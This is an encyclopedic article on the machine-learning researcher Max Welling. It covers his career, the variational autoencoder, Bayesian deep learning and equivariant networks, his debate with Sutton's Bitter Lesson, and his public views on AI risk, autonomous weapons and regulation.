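# Max Welling on AI risk and AI for science

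## Who is Max Welling, and what has he contributed to machine learning?

Max Welling (born 1968) is a Dutch computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. He is a professor at the University of Amsterdam and co-founder and chief technology officer of CuspAI, a company that uses AI to design materials. With his doctoral student Durk Kingma, he invented the variational autoencoder (VAE), a widely used generative model, which learns how data are distributed and can then produce new examples. He has also worked on neural networks that estimate how uncertain their predictions are, which can help people judge how far to rely on an AI system's answers. His other work includes networks with the symmetries of the physical world built in, which can help a system learn more from scarce scientific data.

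### Career

Welling trained as a physicist and earned his doctorate at Utrecht University in 1998 under Gerard 't Hooft, who won a Nobel Prize the following year. The University of Amsterdam's register entry *prof. dr. M. Welling, 1968* lists his thesis as *Classical and quantum gravity in 2+1 dimensions*, a study of gravity in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space and one of time.

He then changed fields. He held postdoctoral posts at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) from 1998 to 2000, University College London from 2000 to 2001 and the University of Toronto from 2001 to 2003, according to a biography on Underline, a platform for conference talks. The speaker's biography for *From Physics to AI to Materials; A Journey from Foundations to Impact* (2026), a talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), says he worked under Pietro Perona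 at Caltech and Geoffrey Hinton in London and Toronto. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, later won a Nobel Prize himself.

Welling took a post at the University of California, Irvine, in 2003 and still held it in January 2013, according to the University of Amsterdam's notice *dr m. welling professor of machine learning* (2013). His Amsterdam chair dates from 11 July 2012. In 2013 he co-founded Scyfer, a university spin-off in deep learning. The chipmaker Qualcomm bought Scyfer in the summer of 2017 and made Welling a vice-president. In September 2021 he moved to Microsoft to head a new research lab in Amsterdam while keeping his chair, as the University of Amsterdam's *Max Welling will lead new Microsoft Research Lab in Amsterdam* (2021) had announced that July. He co-founded CuspAI in 2024.

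### The variational autoencoder

A VAE assumes that data arise from a few hidden variables, written z, that take random values. The model then generates a data point x, such as an image, from z with some further randomness. For handwritten digits, the hidden variables might correspond to slant or stroke width. Learning the model means finding network weights that make the real images probable. But the probability of an image is an integral over every possible value of z, which nobody can compute once a neural network links z to x. Inferring an image's hidden variables is just as hard.

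Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, got round both problems by training two networks together. The encoder takes an image and returns a probability distribution over codes: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each hidden variable. The decoder takes one code drawn from that distribution and returns a probability distribution over images. Training raises a quantity that can never exceed the log-probability of the image:

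log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution. The expectation E is the reconstruction log-likelihood, which is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(z), the model's distribution over codes before it is given an image. Kingma and Welling used a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gap between the two sides of the inequality equals the encoder's remaining error about which codes belong to the image, so raising the right-hand side makes the images more probable, shrinks that error, or both.

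For one hidden variable the KL term has an exact formula, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). Take a code with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5:

½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. With a mean of 0, the same code would have a penalty of 0.318 nats. Moving the mean to 1 adds half a nat, which improves the training objective only if the reconstruction log-likelihood rises by more than that. The penalty keeps codes close to the prior, so after training a user can draw z from the standard normal distribution, feed it to the decoder and expect a plausible new image.

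One technical obstacle remains. Training adjusts weights by following gradients, and a random draw has no obvious gradient. The standard estimator for this situation had such high variance that Kingma and Welling judged it impractical. They moved the randomness outside the network:

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution. If ε comes out as 0.4, the code above becomes 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. With ε fixed, z changes by 1 for each unit change in μ and by 0.4 for each unit change in σ, and ordinary gradient methods can use both numbers.

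Kingma and Welling compared the VAE with an older technique, the wake-sleep algorithm, on handwritten digits and a small set of face images. The VAE learned considerably faster and reached a better solution in every experiment. One random draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100 images. Adding more hidden variables than necessary did not cause overfitting (memorising the training data), and they attributed this to the KL term.

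Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra independently developed a similar method. ICLR (2024) noted their concurrent work when it gave the VAE paper the conference's first Test of Time award.

### Bayesian deep learning

A VAE has a distribution over codes but usually only one set of weights. Many other sets would fit the training data about as well, and they can give very different predictions on an unfamiliar input. Bayesian deep learning trains neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights, so that predictions include a measure of uncertainty. In principle, Bayes' rule gives this distribution, called the posterior, by multiplying the prior probability of the weights by the probability they assign to the data, then normalising. The posterior of a neural network is far too complicated to write down, but researchers can try to draw samples from it, each a complete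 set of weights.

In 2011 the available sampling methods had to process the whole dataset at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, found a way to use small batches. Their update rule changes the weights θ by

Δθ = (s/2) × [∇ log p(θ) + (N/n) × Σ ∇ log p(xᵢ | θ)] + η

Here s is the step size, N is the number of examples in the dataset, and n is the number in the batch. The bracket estimates the direction in which the posterior probability rises fastest, and the factor N/n scales up the batch's contribution to approximate that of the whole dataset. The last term, η, is random noise with mean 0 and variance s.

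Without the noise term η, this is ordinary stochastic gradient training, which climbs to a peak of the posterior and settles there. The noise keeps pushing the weights off the peak while the gradient pulls them back. Physicists use the same mathematics, known as Langevin dynamics, to describe a particle jostled by its surroundings. When the variance of the noise matches the step size, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, so weights recorded during the process serve as samples from the posterior.

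Each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, which adds accidental noise. This noise has variance (s/2)² × V, where s is the step size and V depends on the data, while the deliberate noise has variance s. The ratio of the two variances is thus sV/4, and shrinking the step from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes it a hundred times smaller. Training therefore begins as ordinary optimisation and turns into sampling as the steps shrink, with no change to the update rule. Welling and Teh ran the method with these step sizes on a toy model with two parameters and 100 data points, and accurately recovered the shape of its posterior, which has two separate peaks. Crossing the posterior takes on the order of a full pass through the data, and they wrote that the method is not "a silver bullet". The paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's ten-year Test of Time award in 2021.

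Suppose three sampled networks are given the same skin image and output probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 that it shows a malignant growth. Their average is 0.55, the same as if all three had output 0.55, but here the networks disagree. A standard measure of disagreement takes the entropy of the averaged prediction (its total uncertainty, here 0.688 nats) and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions (0.399 nats). The remaining 0.289 nats is uncertainty about which network is right, and more data could reduce it. If all three networks output 0.55, the remainder is zero and all the uncertainty is about the case itself. A hospital could use a high disagreement score as a signal to call in a doctor or collect more images of that kind.

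*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) mentions using the same signal in AI safety, to decide when an AI system should seek human oversight, and in automated materials research, to choose experiments.

All this takes a lot of computation with large models, because each sample is an entire network and a prediction requires running every one of them. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who advocate sampling, estimate in *Position* that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary network. Current applications of sampling typically involve millions of weights, while the largest language models have over a trillion. Sommer and Rügamer concede that the benefit for open-ended text generation is still unclear. They see a better case for sampling when a language model sorts inputs into categories, as in medical triage.

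To reduce the computation, they propose sampling only a small part of the model. In one experiment they cite, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The score for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.80 to 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the model became slightly worse at predicting English text. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this approach to a model with 32 billion weights, up from 7 billion in the earlier Bayesian work it builds on. It applies the Bayesian treatment to adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen network. A rival technique, the Laplace approximation, ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. Deep ensembles, several networks trained from different random starting points, often scored best.

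Disagreement also cannot reveal a mistake that all the samples share. If the three networks had all output 0.95 and the growth was harmless, the disagreement score would have been zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this problem across families of public language models by dividing each model's avoidable error into a part that pooling several models removes, which disagreement makes visible, and a shared part that remains after pooling. Both parts shrink as models grow, and the shared part shrinks faster. In Delphi, one of the families, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 37 per cent and the shared part by about 53 per cent. Disagreement therefore reveals a greater share of the avoidable error in larger models, which is encouraging for Welling's line of work. But they also found that models disagree less the more of their training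 they have in common. They expect this to affect ensembles of adapters, the method that is practical for large models, which would therefore tend to understate uncertainty.

### Inductive bias and equivariance

To generalise from examples, a neural network needs an inductive bias, which is an assumption built into the model before it sees data. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, apply the same small filter at every position. This assumes that a cat on the left of a picture looks like a cat on the right, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise cats separately in each position.

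Much of Welling's research since 2016 extends this idea to other symmetries. The central notion is equivariance, the property that transforming a network's input transforms its output in a matching way. In symbols, a network Φ is equivariant if

Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x)

where T is a transformation of the input, such as a rotation, and T′ is the corresponding transformation of the output. If T′ leaves the output unchanged, the network is invariant, which is a special case.

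Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule, and the force on one hydrogen atom is (2, 0, 0), an arrow of length 2 along the x-axis. If the whole molecule turns 90 degrees around the z-axis, the arrow should turn with it and become (0, 2, 0). An equivariant network gives this answer automatically, even if every molecule in its training data faced one way. The molecule's energy is a single number that doesn't change with rotation, so a network that predicts energy should be invariant. A network without such a built-in symmetry has to learn from examples that the turned molecule is the same molecule.

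Garcia Satorras, Hoogeboom and Welling (2021), in *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, achieved this with simple means. Their network first computes a message between each pair of atoms from the atoms' features and the squared distance between them. Rotation does not change distances, so it does not change the messages. The network then moves each atom's coordinates:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + C × Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ) × w(mᵢⱼ)

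The difference xᵢ − xⱼ is an arrow from atom j to atom i, w(mᵢⱼ) is a number that the network computes from the message, and C is a constant. When the molecule turns, the arrows turn with it and the numbers stay the same, so the new coordinates turn as well. Earlier methods relied on spherical harmonics, functions that require a lot of computation. The simpler network matched or came close to the best results in predicting molecular properties and the motion of charged particles.

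The research began with flat images. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, showed that an ordinary convolutional network is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. They had each filter scan the image in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and recorded which orientation had responded. A version that also handles mirror images uses eight orientations. Recording the orientation matters because a network that discarded it early could detect two eyes and a mouth but not whether they form a face. Their networks set records at the time on two standard tests. The error rate was 2.28 per cent on rotated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was 6.46 per cent, or 4.19 per cent when they added altered copies of the images to the training set.

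An inductive bias helps only when the assumption behind it holds. For example, a classifier that gives the same output however an image is rotated can't tell a 6 from a 9. Taco Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Equivariant convolutional networks* (2021), argues for building symmetry into networks where labelled data are expensive, as in medical imaging. Welling has argued publicly about whether built-in assumptions still help when data are plentiful.

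### Students and Amsterdam laboratories

Cohen received his doctorate with distinction on 9 June 2021 under Welling's supervision, according to the University of Amsterdam's register entry *T.S. Cohen, 1988*. Kingma received his, also with distinction, on 25 October 2017, according to the university's entry *D.P. Kingma, 1983*. Amsterdam Science Park (2024), the campus where CuspAI has an office, named both men and a third former doctoral student, Thomas Kipf, in an interview with Welling.

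Kingma's most widely used result after the VAE is Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. Welling is not an author, so he deserves credit as a supervisor. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. Multiplying all the gradients by ten leaves the steps practically unchanged, which spares users much manual tuning. ICLR (2025) gave the paper a Test of Time award and called Adam "the default optimizer for countless state-of-the-art models".

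Kipf worked on graphs, which are sets of items with links between them, such as scientific papers that cite one another. He and Welling presented the graph convolutional network in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). In each layer, every item's features mix with those of its neighbours, and learned weights then transform the result. If two papers cite only each other, mixing gives each one the average of their features. A second layer brings in neighbours of neighbours. The network can then classify thousands of papers by subject from a small number of labelled ones, because information about the labels spreads along the links. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer network that ignored the links scored 0.559, while a two-layer graph convolutional network scored 0.798. This design,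 too, is equivariant, since listing the papers in a different order only reorders the answers to match.

Welling heads the Amsterdam Machine Learning Lab (AMLAB). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) profile *Max Welling* also lists him as co-director of three other labs at the university: QUVA, a joint venture with Qualcomm; DELTA, a joint venture with the engineering company Bosch; and AML4Health. He co-founded the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national organisation, and helped found ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres.

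On 4 March 2026, Welling received the Dutch AI Award, an annual prize for contributions to AI in the Netherlands. The University of Amsterdam reported that the jury considered his contribution to the country's AI ecosystem the most significant. The jury pointed to his widely cited publications, his part in setting up ELLIS and his work at CuspAI.

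## Does he think more data and computing power are enough?

Welling accepts that more data and computing power are enough where data are plentiful, but not elsewhere. He set out this position in a short essay in spring 2019, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* A year earlier he had argued that energy will limit how far AI can grow by using more computing power. In 2026 he has been looking to physics for new kinds of neural network.

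### The reply to Sutton

The essay was a reply to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. He wrote that such knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress, so researchers should build systems that search and learn for themselves.

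Sutton included symmetries among the things researchers should stop building into AI systems, which directly conflicts with Welling's work on equivariance. But he also noted that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, so he did not claim that networks need no built-in structure.

Welling replied that the answer depends on how much data there is. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes him as calling the bias-variance trade-off the most fundamental lesson of machine learning. A model's expected error, leaving aside noise that no model can predict, has two parts:

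error = bias² + variance

Bias is error from wrong assumptions, and variance is error from fitting chance features of a particular training set. Suppose a simple model has 2 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and a squared bias of 0.05 because its assumptions are slightly wrong, while a flexible model has 50 parameters and no bias. If both models are linear and the noise has variance 1, the variance part of the error, averaged over the training inputs, is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 100 examples, the simple model's error is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 and the flexible model's is 0.50. With 10,000 examples, the simple model's error is 0.0502 and the flexible model's is 0.005. The flexible model has the lower error above 960 examples.

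Welling therefore conceded Sutton's point for problems with sufficient data. Elsewhere, he wrote, people have to fill the gaps with human knowledge.

The same arithmetic shows what the two men still disagree about. If the simple model's assumptions were right, its bias would be zero and it would win with any amount of data, though its lead would shrink from 0.48 at 100 examples to 0.0048 at 10,000. So there is no statistical reason to drop a true assumption. Sutton's reasons are practical. He argues that human knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale up, and that researchers who spend time on one approach can't spend it on the other.

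Welling's main example was the self-driving car. He argued that more computing power can't solve most of that problem, and that developers need to give their models stronger assumptions, such as an understanding of physics. Chess and Go, two of Sutton's examples, are different because a computer can play against itself and produce as many games as its owners can pay for. Rare accidents on real roads can't be produced this way. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million kilometres, a fleet that records 100 million kilometres will capture about ten cases, and more computing power won't increase that number.

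Physics is most useful when a model has to predict outside the range of its data. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 5 metres to brake from 30 km/h needs about 14 metres from 50 km/h and about 56 metres from 100 km/h. A straight line through the first two points predicts only 36.5 metres from 100 km/h. A model based on friction, which causes the braking, also works when the friction changes, because halving the friction doubles the distance.

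Welling suggested that generative models could also help with generalisation. They may be able to produce combinations that nobody has recorded, such as a cyclist in snow at night. He added that artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would need model-based reinforcement learning. In this approach, a program plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions.

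Later progress in games partly supports both Welling and Sutton. MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plans with a model, as Welling wanted, but it learned that model from experience. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that MuZero mastered board games and 57 Atari video games without any hand-engineered features.

### Intelligence per kilowatt-hour

In 2015 Welling described the growth of computing power, data and model capacity with some enthusiasm. His slides, *Big Data & Deep Learning* (Welling, 2015), present all three as exponential growth laws. In July 2018, by then at Qualcomm, he gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning about the energy this growth uses. In *Intelligence per Kilowatthour*, Welling (2018) proposed judging AI algorithms by how much intelligence they provide per unit of energy.

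Part of the case was commercial. A phone or a hearing aid has a small battery and must not get hot. Qualcomm's *Accelerating algorithmic and hardware advancements for power efficient on-device AI* (2018), a presentation from the same month, adds that some services may be viable only if each use costs as little as a millionth of a dollar. It credits Welling with estimating that the brain is 100 times as energy-efficient as the hardware of the time. Qualcomm sells low-power chips, so it had an interest in this argument.

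The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also replied to Sutton in 2019, compared this with about 2,500 watts for the computer in a self-driving car. The computer uses about 125 times as much power, which is close to Welling's figure. But this ratio doesn't measure ability, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence, so "intelligence per kilowatt-hour" is a usable measure only when two systems perform the same task.

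Welling's technical argument starts from free energy. In physics this is energy minus temperature times entropy, and a system held at a fixed temperature settles where it is lowest. In slides from 2024, Welling, in *Free Energy is All You Need*, writes the machine-learning version in the same form:

F = E[−log p(x, z)] − S(q)

The first term acts as the energy, which is low when the hidden variables z are plausible and explain the data x well. S(q) is the entropy of the distribution q over those variables. F is the VAE's training objective with the sign reversed, so training a VAE lowers a free energy.

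Bayesian deep learning replaces z with the network's weights. Free energy then becomes the average misfit to the data plus the KL divergence between the distribution over the weights and their prior. The KL divergence measures how much information the weights hold. This idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Hinton and a colleague, which Welling credited in his keynote.

Two example weights show how this leads to compression. Both have a standard normal prior, so the KL formula for a VAE's codes also applies to them. After training, the first weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives a KL term of 4.23 nats, or about 6 bits. The second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9, which gives a KL term of only 0.02 bits. A standard computer format uses 32 bits for each weight.

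The data barely constrain the second weight, so engineers can try removing it, which is called pruning. The first weight matters, but its value is uncertain by about 0.01, so they can store it at lower precision. Spreading the 256 levels of an 8-bit format between −3 and 3 gives a typical rounding error of 0.007, which is less than the weight's uncertainty.

Lower precision saves energy in two ways. Long multiplication of two 32-bit whole numbers requires 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, while two 8-bit numbers require 64, a sixteenth as many. Fetching an 8-bit weight from memory also means moving a quarter as many bits. Suppose a chip spends half its energy on multiplying and half on moving weights, and that both costs fall in these proportions. Its consumption drops to

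0.5/16 + 0.5/4 = 0.156

of the original, a saving of 84 per cent. Real savings depend on the chip.

The reported results for pruning vary widely. Qualcomm shrank ResNet-18, an image classifier, to a third of its size with close to the same accuracy. In its report on the keynote, RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, said that compression sometimes reaches 99.5 per cent (2018). Removing connections saves energy only if the chip can skip the missing ones, and Qualcomm listed this among its research topics.

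*[ICML 2018] Day 3* (2018), an attendee's account, describes Welling's argument as coming full circle, from energy in physics to Bayesian learning and back to networks that use less power. However, the "energy" in a network's free energy is a measure of probability rather than physical energy. Lowering it doesn't by itself save electricity, and the saving comes from compression instead.

In a September 2025 interview with World Summit AI, a conference organiser, Welling said that the current rate of data-centre growth "can't go on forever", because it would use too much energy and could add to air pollution. He called for more efficient AI that works more like the brain.

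He gave no date or ceiling, so the remark is hard to test. A chart in the 2018 presentation, also credited to him, was more specific, projecting networks with 100 trillion connections, about the capacity of the human brain, by 2025. The largest language models have over a trillion, so that projection was much too high. Greater efficiency also doesn't guarantee lower energy use. If each answer takes a tenth of the energy but people ask for twenty times as many, the total doubles.

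### New architectures from physics

In the abstract for his talk on 22 June 2026 at AMOLF, a physics institute in Amsterdam, Welling asked whether the field rewards strange new ideas or "engineering, scaling and bold numbers". He then proposed that spontaneous symmetry breaking may be at the root of modern AI. He had given a keynote with the same title at ICLR on 23 April.

This term from physics describes a system whose laws favour no direction but which has to settle in one. Take a point with coordinates x and y and the energy

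V = (x² + y² − 1)²

Rotating the point around the centre doesn't change V, so the rule is symmetric. The energy is 1 at the centre and 0 everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The point will come to rest somewhere on that circle, and its position then picks out one direction. Pushing it outwards to a radius of 1.1 raises the energy to 0.044, while sliding it along the circle leaves the energy at 0. Physicists call this kind of free movement a Goldstone mode.

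Free movement of this kind could help information survive in a deep network. A signal that loses 10 per cent of its strength at every layer has 0.5 per cent left after 50 layers. But if each layer treats a pair of numbers as an arrow, is equivariant to rotation and pulls the arrow's length towards 1, two inputs that differ only in angle will differ by the same angle after any number of layers. If the layers instead shrink the arrow to nothing, the symmetry remains unbroken and the angle is lost. Welling's abstract connects internal symmetries with capsules, groups of neurons that work together and can represent something like this arrow.

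He took the argument further in August on the TWIML AI podcast. In *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026), he argued that waves may become a new computational primitive, a basic operation used to build networks. A standard layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a simple function to the result. In a wave-based network, activity could instead pass between neighbouring neurons and reach distant ones over many steps, like a ripple on a pond.

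These proposals conflict less with Sutton's essay than Welling's earlier work does. An equivariant network for molecules builds in the fact that a molecule's orientation doesn't matter. A wave-based layer builds in no facts about language or images, so it could count as one of the general methods Sutton recommends. The test would be whether it improves with more computing power as reliably as existing designs do.

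Welling also has a successful precedent in diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. They have their roots in the physics of systems out of equilibrium, as he noted in a December 2023 abstract. *Generative AI and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (Welling, Lu and Holdijk, 2026), which Cambridge University Press scheduled for 31 July, uses free energy to connect VAEs, diffusion models and other methods with the thermodynamics of small, fluctuating systems. One such connection, from Welling's 2024 slides, is that the faster a diffusion process generates a sample, the more work it dissipates as heat. This relation is theoretical and does not predict how much electricity today's chips use. Diffusion models also owe much of their success to large datasets and computers, so they are evidence for combining physics with scaling.

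### Evidence for and against built-in structure

General models have gone much further through scaling than many researchers expected in 2019. Sutton is not sure that language models support his view as clearly as they seem to. Rogers (2026) quotes him as saying in September 2025 that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are the kind of case Welling had conceded.

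The supply of data is limited. The Next Web reports that Sutton called the industry's turn to synthetic data, text written by other models, "a big mistake". He wants AI to learn from experience instead. So he and Welling both see data as a constraint, but Sutton doesn't propose to make up for the lack of it with human assumptions.

A weakness of Welling's 2019 position is that whenever a scaled model succeeds, he can say it had enough data. The position yields a prediction only if someone states beforehand how much data a problem needs, and the trade-off alone doesn't determine that amount.

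AlphaFold 3 is harder for him to explain. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with a final stage that respected rotational symmetry. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson and colleagues replaced this stage with a diffusion model that has no built-in equivariance, and trained it on randomly rotated structures instead. The new system covers more kinds of molecule and is more accurate on protein complexes, in a field where experimental data are expensive. The designers still used their knowledge that orientation doesn't matter, but put it into the training data. They also kept other layers designed for molecular structure.

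In February 2026, the hosts of Latent Space, a technology podcast, asked Welling why researchers don't simply train models on altered copies of the data. He described a trade-off between inductive bias and the scale of data, much as he had in 2019. His claims for equivariance are also measured. He wrote in the 2023 abstract of *Physics Priors in Machine Learning* that it "sometimes dramatically reduces" the number of examples a model needs.

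In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer and colleagues (2024), including Welling's former student Taco Cohen, ran a controlled test of this on simulated interactions between rigid objects. The equivariant network learned more from the same data, though an ordinary network trained on altered copies of that data could catch up after enough passes through them. But the equivariant network did better at every computing budget they tried. This contradicts the idea that built-in symmetry is useful only when computing power is scarce, at least for a problem whose symmetry is exact.

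Researchers in other fields disagree about what counts as a built-in assumption. Brown IVL (2026), a computer-vision group, rejects the view that three-dimensional representations are the kind of hand-crafted structure Sutton warned against. It argues that even huge amounts of ordinary video lack the information about contact that a robot needs to handle objects delicately.

Even Sutton's historical examples are less one-sided than he suggests in his essay. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second. But Nielsen points out that it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge of chess. He guesses that a method like MuZero's would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. Nielsen also objects that Sutton's claim is about what works "ultimately", and so is no guide to what a researcher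 should do in the next five or ten years.

The physicist Kyle Cranmer, who took up the debate in his 2025 essay *The Bittersweet Lesson*, has given the strongest example on Welling's side. In a comment that Nielsen quotes, Cranmer says that ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless for some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid of points, but that it works once researchers build in the symmetries. He suggests that a network without them may need exponentially more data and computing power.

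The size of the symmetry helps explain the contrast with AlphaFold 3. Three angles describe every rotation of a molecule, so randomly rotated copies soon cover the possibilities. In many lattice theories, the symmetry acts separately at each point. With only two options at each of 100 points, one configuration has 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent versions, about 10³⁰, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed with Cranmer and thought the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically.

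## What has he said about the dangers of AI and how to govern it?

Welling has warned about manipulation, threats to democracy, the misuse of powerful tools and the loss of privacy, and he has signed a call to ban autonomous weapons. In 2015 he asked whether AI could accelerate out of control, but did not answer. In 2023 he proposed regulating AI applications according to their risk. Most of these statements come from short notes, slides and interviews, and don't amount to a full theory of AI risk.

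### Questions and warnings before ChatGPT

Welling wrote a short note, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, on 31 January 2015. In it he compared AI with the axe and nuclear fission, which people have used both to build and to kill. He also discussed the singularity, Ray Kurzweil's term for a point at which technological progress becomes explosive. He asked whether it was something to worry about, whether AI would seriously threaten humanity even without it, and what an uncontrolled acceleration would require, but he left all three questions open.

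He also asked whether signing a recent open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks, meant agreeing that AI was an immediate danger. In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want. They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but did not call AI an immediate danger or predict a catastrophe.

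Welling was more definite about what he called "more realistic short term threats". He wrote that the mass collection of personal data by governments and companies was a real threat to privacy, and that supposedly anonymous datasets do not protect people. His example was the researcher Latanya Sweeney, who found the health records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching anonymised medical data with the public voter register. By Sweeney's account, six people in the governor's city shared his date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode, so the three details together identified him.

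He also saw a downside to strict privacy rules, which might prevent doctors from combining records to tailor treatments to patients. Later, while at Qualcomm, he argued in an interview for the Rathenau Instituut's *Innovating with AI in healthcare* that Europe first needs to get the collection and exchange of health data in order.

The other short-term threat in the 2015 note was prediction. Welling asked whether people would be comfortable if Facebook understood their needs better than they did. He also pointed out that when an insurer lowers the price for low-risk customers, everyone else pays more. Suppose 100 customers cost an insurer €100,000 a year and each pays €1,000. If the insurer identifies 50 who cost €600 each and charges them that amount, the other 50 have to pay €1,400. Welling thought it reasonable to base car insurance on driving behaviour, but much less reasonable to base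 health insurance on genes.

His public appearances over the next few years covered similar topics, though the surviving announcements are mostly in the organisers' words. In 2016, VPRO's Dutch broadcast interview *Het Marathoninterview* introduced him by mentioning his research and a forthcoming lecture on when machines will really understand people. For a lecture that November, the University of Twente (2016) wrote that a universal intelligent machine was "still a long way off".

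On 8 April 2019 Welling spoke in Amsterdam on the benefits and threats of AI. The organiser's announcement, Science and Cocktails' *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity or Threat?* (2019), lists questions about whether AI will destroy jobs, discriminate, manipulate voters or threaten human existence, but doesn't include his answers.

### Autonomous weapons

In the 2015 note, Welling wrote that AI could do serious harm in the arms industry. He asked whether researchers should refuse money from military agencies, but didn't answer the question. His biography for the 2019 talk lists an earlier grant from ONR-MURI, a US military research programme.

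He later signed an open letter to the Dutch government about autonomous weapons. The letter is undated, but the University of Groningen's *Media contributions* page lists press coverage of it on 30 November 2020. The published text, *Ondertekenaars open brief van wetenschappers over autonome wapens*, lists Welling sixteenth among 177 signatories.

They asked the government to support a preventive ban on lethal weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. They also wanted it to declare that the Netherlands would never develop, acquire or deploy such weapons. They said these weapons would make it easier to start a war, could escalate conflicts quickly and would leave it unclear who was responsible for a killing. They argued for acting early because a ban would be very hard to achieve once the weapons existed. In *Dutch scientists call for ban on killer robots*, the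 peace organisation PAX wrote that an arms race had already begun, and gave the example of drones that can bomb vehicles after recognising their number plates.

This is the firmest policy demand Welling has signed, although a signature is weaker evidence of his reasoning than his own words would be. Two years earlier, more than 2,400 people signed an international pledge. De Ingenieur's *Ontwikkelaars AI spreken zich uit tegen killer robots* (2018) doesn't list Welling among the Dutch signatories, but it names only some of the people who signed.

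The government's advisers later took a similar position. In *Autonome wapensystemen*, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee on international law urged the government to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which they had not done in 2015. They cited increased investment in such weapons since then, so it is unclear whether the scientists' letter influenced them.

### After ChatGPT

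In *Elsevier Connect Chat with Experts on the Biggest Misconceptions of AI*, an undated report, Welling called AI "a glorified signal processing tool" and also said it could be very beneficial. He was more impressed in 2023, when he prepared two sets of Dutch slides for investment professionals, both titled *Generative AI*. In the October version, he called ChatGPT a "game changer" and rejected the idea that it is a statistical parrot, a system that strings together likely words without understanding them.

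He also labelled ChatGPT "Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). He seems to have meant that its abilities were broad, since he wrote elsewhere in the slides that large language models show a broad form of intelligence. In a policy text from his Qualcomm years, Welling and his co-authors had defined AGI more strictly, as intelligent behaviour that equals a human's. By that definition, calling the ChatGPT of 2023 AGI was a much bolder claim. They had also written that AI would transform the economy without AGI.

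In the other set of slides, Welling said that AI will transform jobs or take them over, particularly in finance, and advised his audience to "anticipate and embrace" this. He also said that deepfakes and fake news may be bad for democracy, and concluded that regulation must limit the dangers. One slide has no text beyond its title, "The Singularity", to show what he thought of it.

In the October slides, he proposed that the government regulate applications according to their level of risk. He considered both extremes, banning nothing and banning everything, bad for the Netherlands. He also called for a rapid response team because the dangers are hard to foresee.

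The team would make up for a limitation of the first proposal. To rank an application by risk, a regulator has to predict how people will use it and what could go wrong. A team could respond to problems the regulator didn't predict, such as a new kind of fraud with cloned voices. But Welling described the idea in a single line and didn't specify who would belong to the team or what powers it would have. A rapid response also works only when the damage is limited or reversible. The Dutch scientists wanted to ban autonomous weapons in advance because they feared the damage from them would be neither.

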